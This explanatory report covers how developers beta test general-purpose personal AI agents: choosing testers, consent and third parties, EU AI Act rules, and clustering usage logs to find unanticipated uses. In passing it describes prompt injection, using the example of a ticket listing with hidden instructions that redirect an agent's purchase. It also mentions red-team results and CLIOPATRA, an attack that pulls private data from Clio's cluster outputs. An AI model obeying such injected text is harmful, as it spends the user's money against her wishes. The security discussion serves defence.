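# Beta testing general-purpose personal agents before release

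## What a beta test of a personal agent is for

A general-purpose personal agent is an AI system that takes actions for one person across that person's accounts and apps. Meta's Muse and OpenAI's dots are current examples. Bhatia (2026) explains in *I've been using an AI agent for a month* that a chatbot drafts an email, while an agent can look up the information, write the message and send it.

In a beta test, people outside the team that built a product use an unfinished version before general release. Software companies have run beta tests for decades, largely to find bugs. Personal agents have bugs too, but a larger unknown for their developers is what people will ask the agents to do. Developers can use a beta test to learn what people request and what happens when the agent acts on those requests.

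### One request, step by step

Suppose a user asks her agent to watch for tickets to a sold-out concert and buy two if any turn up for under $90 each. Meta's launch announcement, *Introducing Muse*, describes all the parts needed for this errand.

The agent runs on its own computer in the cloud, with its own browser, so it can keep checking the ticket site after she closes the app. It can use her stored password for the site without seeing it. If she has connected her calendar, the agent can check that she is free that evening. If its memory includes a past mention that her brother cannot manage stairs, it should skip the upper balcony. When two seats appear at $84, a payment service generates a one-time card number, which hides her real card details. The agent then sends her an approval request, a pause in which it asks its user before a consequential action. Muse does this before it makes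 a purchase or sends an email. A second agent, the Sentinel, runs on the same machine and must approve anything Muse sends to the internet.

Even if all of this works as designed, the evening can still go wrong. She may be asleep when the approval request arrives and lose the seats to somebody else. The $84 may leave out the fees. The note about her brother may be two years out of date. The listing may contain hidden instructions for any AI agent to buy from a different seller. Security researchers use the term prompt injection for text in a web page, email or file that an agent wrongly obeys as an instruction. And if the agent emails her brother an invitation, it involves a third party, someone who never agreed to its use.

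A careful developer could foresee most of that for concert tickets, but it is much harder to do so for errands that nobody at the company has thought of.

### Why nobody can write the list beforehand

Companies publish examples of uses for their agents, but no list covers everything a general-purpose agent is meant to do. OpenAI's *Introducing dots* describes the product as "built to handle everything". The uses OpenAI named at launch included scheduling meetings, making travel arrangements, budgeting and debugging computer systems, according to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*. Two months later, OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gave rather different examples: catching an unexpected rise in an internet bill, starting a refund request for a television whose price had since dropped by $300, and rearranging shifts at a volunteer event.

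What people ask an agent to do depends partly on what it can reach. Ten connected apps make 45 possible pairs and 120 possible sets of three, and a request may need any of them. Users' habits and goals also multiply the possibilities. Caplan (2026), in *How I'm Using AI Agents*, reports a week in which agents booked Amtrak tickets, found a contract he had overlooked and turned his bookshelf into a visual reading list. Mithun MK, in *Your AI agent will run your errands*, describes an IT consultant in Bengaluru who kept throwing out groceries he had forgotten he had, and who is now building an agent. Any developer would have expected requests for train tickets, but might not have thought of the bookshelf or the spoiled groceries.

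One shortcut is to ask people what they want, as OpenAI did for its benchmark of everyday tasks. OpenAI's *LifeVal* introduced the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, in November 2026. *OpenAI 发布 LifeVal 基准* (杨, 2026) reports that the company started from two time-use surveys and then asked 3,995 people where they would most want help from a personal AI assistant. The resulting tasks include finding a kindergarten after a move, buying food within a budget and putting government forms in order. These are real needs that developers should take seriously, but people had these chores long before anyone offered them an agent.

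*Lead Users* (von Hippel, 1986) offers one explanation for why surveys tend to stop there: most potential users of a very novel product lack the experience to give researchers accurate information about their needs. According to *Predicting the Source of Innovation* (von Hippel, 1988), a person asked about such a product has to find the existing routines where it might be used, think up the new routines it would make possible, and compare both with every other way of getting the same result.

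Familiarity with one use of an object makes it harder to think of others. In an experiment by the psychologist Karl Duncker, people had to bend a paper clip into a hook to solve a problem, and those who had just seen the clip holding papers were much less likely to succeed. Duncker had only 14 subjects, but replications with 25 and 57 subjects confirmed the result. This evidence supports claims about AI agents only by analogy.

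Users' reports do fit the analogy. Ortiz (2026), in *Dots opens up*, writes as a sceptic who had rarely found a helpful use for an agent, set up dots on a whim, and was won over by observations it sent unprompted. Ortiz concludes that people need to try the technology to understand its potential. One reporter's change of mind is weak evidence, but Ortiz used the agent before seeing what it was good for, as von Hippel's argument predicts.

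Existing usage records do not fill the gap either. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 tools for agents, reviews earlier usage research and finds that understanding of what agents can act on remains limited. In one large marketplace for access to models, programming accounted for 58% of the tokens (the units of text that models process), so its records are not much help to a developer interested in tasks such as grocery shopping.

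### From employees to everyone

In internal testing, also called dogfooding, a developer's employees use the product in their own work and lives. This is quick and cheap and usually comes first, but employees know how the product works and tend to resemble one another. In August 2025, Anthropic was opening a pilot of Claude for Chrome, which lets its AI model Claude click buttons and fill in forms in a user's browser. Anthropic wrote that internal tests could not reproduce the full variety of ordinary browsing, including the specific requests people make. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the company hoped to learn from the pilot about unsafe user behaviour and new patterns of attack.

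That pilot was a closed beta, in which the developer chooses who gets in, by invitation or from a waiting list. In an open beta, anyone eligible can join, though the developer still labels the product unfinished. "Research preview" is a looser term that companies use to let users know they expect to learn from them, and it can apply to a release of any size. OpenAI used it for Operator, an earlier agent that worked in a web browser, and gave access to a small subset of users. When a reader of OpenAI's education newsletter worried that Operator would enable cheating on a larger scale, OpenAI replied that the team had released it this way to learn from users, and treated the worry as part of the feedback.

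Staged access means letting in successively larger or more varied groups, with a decision between stages. General release is when anyone eligible in a market can use the product without an invitation.

Many developers sell their agents while still testing them, although these terms suggest that testing ends before selling begins. BGR's *Anthropic Just Launched A Claude Agent For The Chrome Browser* reports that only subscribers paying $100 or $200 a month could join the waiting list for the Chrome preview. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, reports that OpenAI first sold Dots to subscribers on a $100 plan, worked with them to refine the product, and then opened it to the $20 plan. Twelve days before that wider opening, Dent (2026), in *OpenAI is testing Dots personal agents*, still described the cheaper plan as a test.

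The first of those stages resembled both a release and a beta. Any subscriber to the expensive plan, in the countries OpenAI served, could use dots without an invitation, as in a release. But Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Ortiz that the limited rollout would help the company and its users learn how people actually use the feature, as a beta would. Altman also said that dots needed a lot of computing power, so some of the learning may have been a by-product of a shortage. Whether a product is "pre-release" is a matter of degree. For judging a test, the label matters less than who has access and whether the developer is still willing to change or withdraw the product because of what they do with it.

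### What a beta can find out

Developers run a beta test of a personal agent to find out what people do with it and what happens when they do. They use other tests to answer other questions.

A benchmark measures how well an agent does tasks that somebody has already chosen. OpenAI's published examples from LifeVal include a score of 93.1% for finding a kindergarten, but that score doesn't show whether parents would give an agent that job.

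In red teaming, people deliberately try to make the system fail or cause harm. Before the Chrome pilot, new defences cut the success rate of four browser-specific types of attack from 35.7% to 0%. Anthropic still wanted the pilot, in part to learn about attacks it had not yet considered. According to *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, real-world monitoring later supplied some of the attacks that Anthropic trains Claude to resist, alongside those from automated attackers and outside red teamers.

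An A/B test gives two randomly chosen groups different versions of a product and compares the versions on a measure picked in advance. A developer who does not yet know what people want from the agent will struggle to pick that measure.

The kind of beta test described here is open-ended, meaning that users choose their own tasks and nobody defines a correct result beforehand. Someone therefore has to look at what the agent did and judge whether it was good, often without knowing exactly what the user wanted.

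Counting the results requires two more terms. A use type is a group of tasks similar enough to count as one use, such as "watch a page for tickets". An unanticipated use is a use type missing from the list the developer wrote down before the test. Without a written list, almost any use will seem obvious in hindsight. The count also depends on how finely the developer divides uses, since watching a page for concert tickets is unanticipated if the list includes only "order groceries", but not if it includes "shopping".

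### Where the method comes from

The term "beta test" comes from software, where developers called testing in-house an alpha test and testing with outsiders a beta test. The idea of studying what people do with a product, as well as whether it breaks, comes more from two lines of research.

One is von Hippel's work on lead users. He reasoned that if ordinary users cannot foresee their needs, a company should study people who already have those needs. He defines lead users as people who face needs months or years before most of a marketplace does, and who stand to benefit significantly from a solution. He and Glen Urban tested the idea on software for designing printed circuit boards. They collected 136 screening questionnaires and looked for respondents who were already designing unusually dense boards and had the most to gain from denser ones.

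OpenAI's account of its early dots customers sounds similar. According to Forlini, the company told reporters that they "represent the power user audience". But paying $100 a month is evidence only for the second trait, because a heavy user may have needs that nobody else will share.

The other line is the technology probe, from research on human-computer interaction. Hutchinson, Mackay and colleagues (2003), in *Technology Probes*, put simple communication devices into the homes of families in France, Sweden and the United States. They wanted to learn about the families, field-test the equipment and prompt ideas for new technology, and they expected people to adapt the devices to their own purposes. One device, the messageProbe, let relatives in different houses leave each other handwritten notes on a shared screen. Three households of an American family had it for six weeks in early 2002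 and wrote more than 120 notes. The trial helped reveal that arranging childcare between the parents and the grandparents was an important issue for the family. It also showed that nobody in the family thought the device reliable enough for important messages. One grandfather, self-conscious about mistakes because the device had no delete function, wrote many of his notes on paper first.

Like a probe, a beta of a personal agent is open-ended, logs use and takes place in real homes, but it differs in ways that make its results harder to interpret. Hutchinson and colleagues kept each probe simple, introduced it early in the design process and did not change it in response to feedback while the families had it. An agent in beta has many functions and is close to a finished product, and its developer keeps changing it. If testers stop using it for some task partway through the beta, they may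 have lost interest, or an update may have broken the task. The researchers also assumed from the start that a probe would change how a family communicated. An agent will likewise affect its testers' behavior, and some of their requests will arise because the agent is there.

### The order of the work

The team first lists the uses it expects, so that it can recognise unexpected ones later. Then it chooses testers and sets the terms of access, including what the agent may view or change and how much of the testers' activity the company may read. Once testers are using the agent, the team sorts the records by type of use and compares those types with the list.

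The developer then has to judge how much a test of that size and length could have revealed, and how far the choice of testers or the novelty of the agent distorted the results. It also has to examine failures separately, since testers will not notice or report all of them.

Finally, the team uses its findings to assess the agent's capabilities and safety. Capability assessments measure what the agent can do and how reliably. Safety assessments judge what harm it could do or allow and whether its safeguards hold. Based on these assessments, the team fixes the safeguards and decides whether to release the agent, widen the test or hold it back.

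## Choosing testers and setting the terms of access

Once a team has written down the uses it expects, it has to decide who will try the agent and on what terms. Both decisions limit what the team can learn from the test. Programmers are unlikely to make the same requests as a retired couple, and few people will ask an agent to rearrange their appointments if it cannot open their calendar.

### Who gets in

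Developers usually draw testers from their own employees, invited outsiders, a waiting list, paying subscribers or the population of one country. Employees are quick to recruit and can report a fault directly to the engineer who can fix it. Outsiders can be invited to fill particular gaps. People on a waiting list are keen and will probably use the agent a lot. Subscribers help pay for the computing. A test in one country involves one legal system and fewer languages.

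Each group is also likely to differ from the people who will eventually use the agent:

| Group | Likely to over-represent | Likely to leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | Working-age people with good incomes and technical skill | Retired people, people on low incomes, people who distrust the company |
| Invited outsiders | Acquaintances of staff, people who write about technology | People outside those circles, including many who speak another language at home |
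| Waiting list | Enthusiasts who follow technology news | People who never hear about the list or need help to sign up |
| Paying subscribers | People with higher incomes who already use AI heavily | Occasional users, people who share a relative's account |
| One country | Users of its main language, shops and banks | People whose errands depend on other languages and institutions |

These are only tendencies, and a team can check them with a short questionnaire at sign-up.

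Disabled people can be missing from every one of these groups. If the app does not work with a screen reader (software that reads the screen aloud), blind testers will soon give up, leaving almost no record of what they wanted.

Equipment requirements also exclude some people. QClaw, a personal agent from the Chinese company Tencent, runs on the user's own computer, so people who use only a phone cannot take part in the beta. Setup requires a desktop download, a QR code and a phone with a camera, according to eWeek's *Tencent Launches QClaw AI Agent Beta to Global Users on Windows, Mac* (2026).

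Shared households are easy to overlook because accounts belong to individuals. If two people who share a kitchen and a bank account each have an agent, both agents may order the same groceries. A developer that admits only one person per address will not see these duplicate orders.

### How four agents reached outsiders

Meta first tested Muse with its employees, who used it under the project name "Hatch" to operate other companies' apps and browse the internet, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta debuts its ‘secure by design’ personal AI agent Muse* (2026). The Information's *Meta Plans to Launch ‘Hatch’ AI Agent Platform in Coming Weeks* then reported, from internal documents, that a launch might be only weeks away. Early on 8 September 2026, *Meta wants you to trust its Muse AI with your calendar* (Gangwar, 2026) relayed a report from the website Testing Catalog that Muse had moved from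 internal testing to a closed test with a waiting list and invite codes. Meta launched the app in the United States the same day, free for anyone to try.

Outsiders may not have had much chance to use Muse before then. Gangwar gives no start date or number of testers, and describes Meta's waiting list as still planned. The end of internal-only testing was still news on launch day, so any test with outsiders was probably short.

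OpenAI took longer to widen access to dots, which it introduced on 29 September for subscribers to its expensive Pro plan. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) record the next steps. On 28 October, OpenAI began letting Pro users in the United States text with their dot, which could text only its user. On 13 November, it began adding ChatGPT Wallet, which lets a dot pay for things with its user's approval, for American Pro subscribers aged 18 or older with an eligible US card.

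Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*, reports that OpenAI also tested dots with selected subscribers to the cheaper Plus plan in November. On 2 December, 64 days after introducing dots, OpenAI opened them to Plus subscribers worldwide. The expansion included the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom and Switzerland, where Ortiz said regulatory approvals had taken extra time.

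OpenAI therefore gave dots new abilities before it gave access to many new kinds of users. Altman hoped to learn how people use dots, but in the first seven weeks the company learned mostly about people who could afford Pro.

Tencent's international beta of QClaw was much smaller than its Chinese one. eWeek reports that the Chinese beta reached a million users within 10 days, and that Tencent revised QClaw's features in more than 80 rounds. Weeks later, in April 2026, the company offered 20,000 places across the United States, Canada, Japan, South Korea and Singapore, with a waiting list for everyone else.

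SpaceXAI's Grok Bot can sign in to a user's digital tools and handle email and research. It was in early beta by 20 September 2026, when *SpaceXAI's Grok Bot is in early beta* (Godwin, 2026) told readers how to try it.

### How many testers, and for how long

With a small group, a team can interview every tester, and a bad mistake by the agent affects few people. A large group will include more people with unusual lives, so the agent will receive more unusual requests.

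But somebody has to study the records. If 1,000 testers each make five requests a day for eight weeks, they will make 280,000 requests. At two minutes each, reading them would take one person about five years of full-time work. Software can do much of the sorting, but people still have to check the results, and a company that admits a million testers in 10 days can look closely at only a tiny fraction of what they do.

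A short test delays the release less and exposes fewer people to an unfinished product, but it can miss errands that people do only once a year, such as filing tax returns. The 64 days before dots reached the Plus plan included Thanksgiving and the start of Christmas shopping, but not the American tax season. A team can fill some of a short test's gaps by recruiting people who are about to move house, have a baby or start caring for a parent.

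### Real accounts or dummy ones

Dummy accounts are much safer than real ones. The agent can delete every email in a fake inbox without hurting anyone, and the developer can plant malicious messages there to see whether the agent obeys them. Employees and red teamers should use dummy accounts for these tests.

An invented inbox is a poor way to discover what people want, however, because it contains none of the tester's real problems, such as an unanswered letter from a landlord or a quarrel over who is hosting Christmas. Testers would have to make up needs to go with it, and they would probably make up the same ones the developer did.

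A tester can compromise by connecting a real calendar but leaving out the bank account, or by letting the agent read her email but not send any. Ortiz reports that OpenAI plans to give each dot its own email address so that users can forward threads they want help with. An agent that received only forwarded mail would see far less of a tester's life, but it would also miss problems that she had not noticed herself.

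### Which permissions

The same trade-off applies to what the agent may do. Broad permissions let testers make more varied requests but give the agent more ways to cause harm. OpenAI added risky abilities to dots one at a time and put limits on each. For example, before a dot pays through Wallet, the user must review the merchant, items and total, then confirm with a face or fingerprint scan.

Adding permissions gradually makes it easier to trace a new problem to its cause. It also affects which uses appear and when. Someone studying the first six weeks of dots would probably underestimate how much people want an agent to shop for them, because Wallet did not exist yet.

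One partial solution is to let testers ask for anything while blocking the most dangerous actions. If a tester asks the agent to transfer $2,000 to her son, the software can block the transfer and the team can still record the request. This works best early on, because people tend to stop asking for things after a few refusals.

### Why testers should not follow a script

Scripted tasks let the team compare results and count failures, for example when 100 testers all ask the agent to book a table for four on Friday. They also let the team make sure that somebody tries a rare but important task, such as cancelling a medical appointment.

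Scripted tasks belong in a benchmark or a separate session with paid testers. A developer can only script tasks it has already thought of, and a tester busy with an assigned task, such as booking a restaurant for someone else, has less time and less reason to try anything new.

Duncker's paper-clip experiment suggests that testers who have just seen an example, such as an agent ordering groceries, may find it harder to think of other uses. But some testers will not know where to start without one. A team can measure the effect by showing examples to a randomly chosen half of the testers and comparing what the two halves do. Everyone still needs safety instructions, such as how to stop the agent and what it cannot undo.

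A company that pays testers for each task will get many tasks, including ones nobody needed. A flat payment for taking part avoids this.

Some agents also bring things up unprompted, as dots did with Ortiz. The team should record whether the person or the agent started each task, since a user who accepts a suggestion may never have thought of that use.

### What testers should know before they agree

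Testers need to know what the company records, who can read it and what the company will do with it. Mentioning "usage data" is not enough when that data may include a bank statement the agent opened to answer a question about rent. The company should state whether it keeps only the requests or also the emails, files and web pages the agent opened, and when it deletes them. It should also name any other companies that handle the data. For example, texts between users and their dots pass through Linq, a messaging provider.

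Meta's policies do not allow it to look inside the virtual machines where users' Muse agents run, but SiliconANGLE reports that David Singleton, a Meta vice president, told *Wired* the company technically could. Meta plans to offer a version that even Meta could not access. That would improve privacy but make it harder for Meta to learn what people do with Muse. Beta testers may reasonably accept less privacy than later customers, as long as the developer tells them they will have less.

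The company should ask testers separately for permission to train models on their data. A tester may be happy for a researcher to read her requests but not for the company to train a model on them. If she changes her mind, the company can delete a stored email, but removing what a model has learned from that email is much harder. Permission to train should not be a condition of joining, because many people who care about privacy would then stay out of the test, and the company could not learn what they would trust an agent to do.

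The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, requires people's freely given, informed consent before they take part in real-world tests of certain risky systems. According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 61*, the developer must first give them clear information about matters including the nature and aims of the test and any inconvenience it may cause them.

### People who never agreed

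A tester can let an agent read her inbox, but other people wrote most of what is in it. For example, her sister's email about a divorce may end up in a company's records. The developer cannot ask the sister for permission in advance, because nobody knows which emails the agent will open, or whom it will write to, until the tester gives it a task. Having the agent ask the tester before it sends an email does not solve this, because she cannot consent for the recipient.

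Developers can at least reduce the intrusion. They can have the agent tell recipients that an AI system wrote the message and give them a way to object. They can also remove names before staff read the records and leave other people's messages out of the training data.

Still, a public beta exposes people to an unfinished agent without asking them. The sister gets no benefit from the test and may never find out about it. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 141* gives the EU's reasoning on a related issue, which is that developers should have to provide guarantees such as informed consent from participants because real-world tests can have consequences for individuals. Guarantees for participants do little for the sister, since she isn't taking part in the test.

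Defenders of betas can reply that the agent will reach such people sooner or later, and that a limited test is safer than a sudden release. Suppose an agent emails the wrong person once in every 10,000 requests. With 1,000 testers making five requests a day, that would happen about once every two days. With a million users making requests at the same rate, it would happen 500 times a day. Finding and fixing the fault during the beta would prevent nearly all of those mistakes.

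This is a good argument for small betas run by developers who are willing to stop them. It does not justify a beta with a million users, which exposes about as many people as a release would, or letting strangers discover faults that employees with dummy accounts could have found first.

### Testing under the EU AI Act

The AI Act does not generally apply to research and testing before a system goes on the market. However, in the text that Mishcon de Reya reproduces, this exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which means testing outside a laboratory or simulation.

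Article 60 of the EU AI Act governs beta tests of "high-risk" systems outside a regulatory sandbox, a scheme in which an authority supervises the development of new systems. The developer must send a testing plan to the national authority and may go ahead if it gets no answer within 30 days, unless national law requires explicit approval. A test may last up to six months, and the developer can extend it by another six after notifying the authority and explaining why. Testers can leave at any time without giving a reason and ask the developer to delete their personal data. The developer must report serious incidents and is liable under existing law for any damage the test causes.

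One of the conditions, that the system's predictions, recommendations and decisions can be reversed and disregarded, would be hard to meet with a personal agent. A tester can discard a draft, but she cannot unsend an email that somebody has read, and she may not get a refund on a plane ticket.

Whether a personal agent counts as high-risk may depend on what its user asks it to do. The category includes systems for uses in Annex III of the Act, which covers eight areas. Addleshaw Goddard lists biometrics, critical infrastructure and employment among them, and WilmerHale's *Measures in Support of Innovation in the European Union's AI Act* (2024) also mentions education. Following amendments in 2026, Article 60 also covers AI in certain regulated products. Ordering groceries fits neither group, but a café owner might ask her agent to rank job applicants, which would fall under employment.

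DLA Piper (2026) reports that companies regularly ask whether multi-purpose tools such as ChatGPT are automatically high-risk for this reason. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the answer would depend largely on how the provider presents the system. If its marketing, terms and technical documents present it as broadly useful and do not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat it as high-risk. Excluding those uses in the terms of service would not help a provider whose advertising promotes them.

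On that reading, a developer that advertises an agent for everything could well have a high-risk system. It has a much better case that Article 60 does not apply if all its materials clearly rule out tasks such as ranking job applicants. The guidelines are a draft, though, and would not be binding even in final form. The obligations for high-risk systems in Annex III will not apply until 2 December 2027.

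Article 60 is meant for tests before a system goes on the market, so it may not cover a paid beta. Bizzaro and Napolitano (2025) write that the Act's requirements apply to products a company sells, licenses or passes to external users. A company that charges $100 a month for its agent would struggle to argue that it is only testing.

Even where Article 60 of the EU AI Act applies, its consent rule protects "subjects", whom the Act defines as people who participate in the test. A tester's sister whose email the agent reads is probably not a subject.

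### A plan for 1,000 testers

Suppose a developer wants to release a personal agent in the United States and can support 1,000 testers, all adults. It could recruit 600 by writing to randomly chosen addresses and 200 through libraries, disability organisations and community groups. Another 100 could be people with unusually heavy needs, whom von Hippel would call lead users. The last 100 could come from the company's own waiting list, so the team can see how much enthusiasts differ from everyone else.

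The quotas below overlap, so a 70-year-old carer who speaks Spanish at home counts towards several. The numbers are a judgement about how many people the team needs to make useful comparisons.

| Characteristic | Quota | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 200 aged 18–29, 350 aged 30–49, 250 aged 50–64, 200 aged 65 or over | Errands change with age, and a waiting list would probably bring in few older people |
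| Disability | At least 200, including 60 who use a screen reader | Some of the people with most to gain from an agent may be unable to use the app |
| Language | At least 200 who mainly speak a language other than English at home, half of them Spanish speakers | One errand may involve a school that writes in English and a grandmother who does not |
| Income | At least 300 from the lowest third of household incomes | A mistaken $80 purchase could leave them unable to pay a bill |
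| Technical skill | At most 200 who write software, and at least 400 who have never used an AI agent | Experienced users may avoid requests that they expect to fail |
| Shared households | 100 pairs who live together, each person with an agent | The team can see what happens when two agents manage the same shopping or money |
| Heavy needs | 100 carers, club organisers and people about to move | They may already have needs that others will have later |

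Each tester would use the agent for eight weeks. The first 50 would start in week 1, another 250 in week 3 and the remaining 700 in week 5, so the whole test would take 12 weeks. Before each new group started, the team would decide whether the faults found so far were serious enough to delay that group.

Testers would choose which of their real accounts to connect. The company could let the first 50 testers use the agent to email only people who had agreed to take part, such as a partner or a friend. The company would not see some uses this way, but the agent would not email strangers while it is least reliable. Later groups could use it to email anyone, but would have to approve each message first. They would also have to approve each purchase, with a limit of $100 each. The company would refund mistaken purchases within a day so that testers with little money could afford to take part.

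The company would pay each tester the same amount, however much they used the agent. Half the testers, chosen at random, would see examples of possible uses. Each tester would decide separately whether the company could train on their data.

When testers drop out, the team should call them to ask why, keep their records unless they ask for deletion, and replace them with people who fill the same quotas. If most of those who leave in the first week are over 65, replacing them with more patient people of the same age would hide a problem with the agent.

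## Finding the uses in the records

A beta test produces many records of requests, clicks, payments and unfinished errands. To find out what people use the agent for, the team has to divide this activity into tasks, group the tasks by type of use and compare those types with the uses it expected.

### Writing down the expected uses

The team should finish its list of expected uses before admitting the first tester, so that hindsight cannot shape the list. The team should then date the list, stop editing it and give a copy to someone outside the team.

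Advertisements are a good source of entries. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (Shome, Krishnan and Das, 2025) reviewed the advertised uses of 102 commercial agents and sorted them into three categories: orchestration, creation and insight. A team could collect uses the same way but would need much narrower categories, because almost any request would fit one of those three and almost nothing would count as unanticipated. The team can also borrow tasks from benchmarks such as LifeVal, and should include misuses it fears, such as reading a partner's messages.

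A short list of expected uses makes a beta seem to have found more new uses than it did, because more of what testers do will be missing from the list. The team can guard against this by asking several colleagues to write lists separately and then merging them. Each entry should have a one-sentence definition and an example, since the team will later have to decide whether real tasks fit it.

### What to log

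For each task, the team should log the request in the tester's own words, the apps the agent opened, the actions it took, its approval requests and the answers, any corrections, and how the task ended. A list of connected apps is not enough because it doesn't show whether the agent used them. Merlin Stein's *How are AI agents used?* has a similar limitation, since it could track which tools people downloaded but not whether their agents ever used them.

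Corrections and interruptions are easy to misread. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used Claude to judge why users had interrupted Claude Code, the company's coding agent, in a sample of 500,000 interruptions. In 32% of cases the user was supplying missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. But in 7% the user had already received enough help to carry on alone. A team that counted every interruption as a failure would record those successes as failures.

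Abandonment is harder still to define. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) counts a troubled coding session as abandoned if it failed and produced no code. Most errands produce no code even when they succeed, so a personal agent needs another rule. One option is to call a task abandoned when the tester has not answered a question from the agent for a week. Silence alone is a poor sign, because someone waiting for concert tickets may have nothing to add for a month.

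### Dividing a long record into tasks

Suppose a tester's agent checks a ticket site every ten minutes for three weeks and also places one grocery order. The checks add up to 3,024 actions, and the order takes perhaps 40. Watching for tickets then makes up almost 99% of that tester's use if the team counts actions, but 50% if it counts tasks.

When Anthropic studied agents that other companies had built on its models, it could not link their separate requests into sessions, so it analysed individual tool calls. Anthropic acknowledged that sampling this way over-represents work that takes many steps. The developer of a personal agent can avoid this problem by giving each task its own identifier from the start.

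The team still has to decide where one task ends and the next begins. *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling* (2026) uses a scheme that divides follow-up messages into four kinds: extending the previous task, retrying it, asking for a variant, and making a completely new request. A team could start a new task only for the last kind, but people will disagree about some extensions. If a tester gets concert tickets and then asks for a hotel nearby, she is extending her evening out, but booking a hotel is a different use. A workable rule is to start a new task whenever the message would make sense as a request on its own.

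Some records will contain no recognisable task. In three public collections of chatbot conversations, between 10% and 13% of the material was labelled "No Clear Task" under the same scheme. The team should set these records aside and look through them, since a strange request can easily end up there.

### How Clio groups conversations

People can sort a few hundred tasks by hand. For larger numbers, the best-documented method is Clio, which Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) built to study how people use Claude without having staff read the conversations.

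Clio first extracts attributes of each conversation, called facets. Software can compute some of them, such as the number of messages. For others, a language model answers a question about the conversation, such as what the user wanted overall. It answers in at most two sentences and leaves out names, places and other identifying details.

Another model then turns each summary into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers. Summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers, so software can treat them as points in space and measure how far apart they are.

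Next, an algorithm called k-means divides the points into clusters. It starts with *k* centres and assigns every point to the nearest one. It then moves each centre to the average position of its points, and repeats both steps until the clusters stop changing much. The analyst chooses *k*, so the number of clusters is not a finding about users. Tamkin and colleagues found that the method worked surprisingly well even though conversations vary continuously and do not fall into neat groups.

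Clio discards clusters that come from too few accounts or contain too few conversations. Anthropic does not publish the thresholds, but *CLIOPATRA* (2026), which presents an attack for extracting private information from Clio's results, gives a minimum of 50 conversations as an example.

To name a cluster, a model reads 50 summaries from inside it and the 50 nearest summaries from outside it, then writes a description and a name of at most ten words. The outside summaries help it choose a name that distinguishes the cluster from its neighbours. A separate privacy check scores each description from 1 (identifies a person or small group) to 5 (entirely general). Clio removes descriptions that reveal private information.

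Finally, Clio groups the clusters into broader ones, aiming to reduce their number by the same factor at each level. A run with 1,000 small clusters and 10 broad ones would have about 100 in between. Each level loses detail, so a top-level label may not show what a user asked. In one public example, a player asked why their crew in a Roblox game would want ranked matches when the top crews were online. Clio put this under "Advise on competitive gaming strategies and rankings" and, two levels up at the top, under "Create and analyze diverse media content and entertainment".

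Clio is cheap and fairly accurate. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49 at 2024 prices. At that rate, the 280,000 requests in the earlier example would cost about $137, although an agent's records are much longer than those conversations. In a test, Clio sorted 19,476 artificial conversations into 20 broad topics and got 94% right. This is good evidence that it can recover common topics, but the test did not measure how well it finds rare ones.

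The researchers also checked its summaries of 100 randomly chosen conversations by hand, and 93 were accurate. The main fault was that summaries of long conversations about several topics left out some requests. A personal agent's records are often long and cover several topics, which is another reason to divide them into tasks first.

Several clusters may describe the same behaviour, so a person has to merge duplicates before anyone reports how many types of use were found in the beta.

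Teams can also cluster units smaller than whole conversations. *Taxi* (Dar, 2026) describes a system from the security company Rival that clusters the individual steps of an agent's work, including messages, tool calls and their results. This helps find repeated errors or wasted effort. But many different errands share the same steps, such as opening a web page and filling in a form, so a team looking for uses should cluster what people asked for.

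### Why fixed categories miss new uses

Many usage studies start with a fixed set of categories and have a model assign each task to one of them. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) did this for Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other work. The study's classifier labels each request by the outcome the user wanted and ignores the tools the agent used. Fixed categories make it easy to compare groups of users, or the second week of a test with the eighth.

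Predefined categories cannot reveal a use that nobody included. In the Codex scheme, looking up travel options falls under "Web Search", along with looking up facts and current events, so a sudden interest in planning pilgrimages would appear only as more web searching. Johnston and colleagues also left requests labelled "other" out of their main comparison. That was reasonable for comparing known kinds of work, but a team looking for unanticipated uses should read those requests first. When the researchers sorted users by persona, none of the named personal categories was larger than "other personal".

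Clusters can become just as rigid if the team stops updating them. In the simplest version of Taxi, software assigns each new step to the closest existing cluster, even if the step doesn't belong in any of them. Dar warns that old categories can distort how people see new data, and describes another version in which a model can answer "none of these".

A team can combine the two approaches by clustering the first two weeks of tasks, writing definitions from the clusters and using those to classify later tasks, with "none of these" as an option. Every week or two, it can cluster the tasks that fit no definition and add new ones. It should number each version of the categories and reclassify older tasks when the categories change. Otherwise, a use may seem to have started on the day the team named it.

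### From 20 tasks to 11 use types

Suppose 20 testers each give an agent one task. The team's dated list contains six uses, each with an example. After clustering the tasks and merging duplicates, the team has 11 use types:

| Use type | What testers asked for | Example on the dated list |
|---|---|---|
| Order groceries | Order the weekly shop; repeat last week's order without the eggs; send soup to a sick neighbour | Order the weekly shop |
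| Arrange appointments | Move the dentist to Friday; move a haircut to after work; find an hour when three cousins can talk | Move an appointment |
| Book travel | Book a train to Philadelphia; find a hotel near a hospital | Book a train |
| Write emails | Answer the landlord about a leak; answer a teacher about a field trip; write a condolence note | Answer an email |
| Watch a page for tickets | Buy two concert tickets if they drop below $90 | Watch for concert tickets |
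| Cancel a service or get a refund | Cancel a gym membership | Cancel a subscription |
| Watch a page for other news | Look for a free space at a campsite; check each morning whether snow has closed the school | None |
| Check a bill | Compare a hospital bill with the insurer's letter; compare an electricity bill with photos of the meter | None |
| Keep track of a relative's medicines | Work out which of Dad's pills will run out first | None |
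| Split shared costs | Work out who owes what after a trip | None |
| Use up food | Plan meals around what is about to spoil | None |

Five of the 11 use types, or 45%, are missing from the list. They account for seven of the 20 tasks, or 35%.

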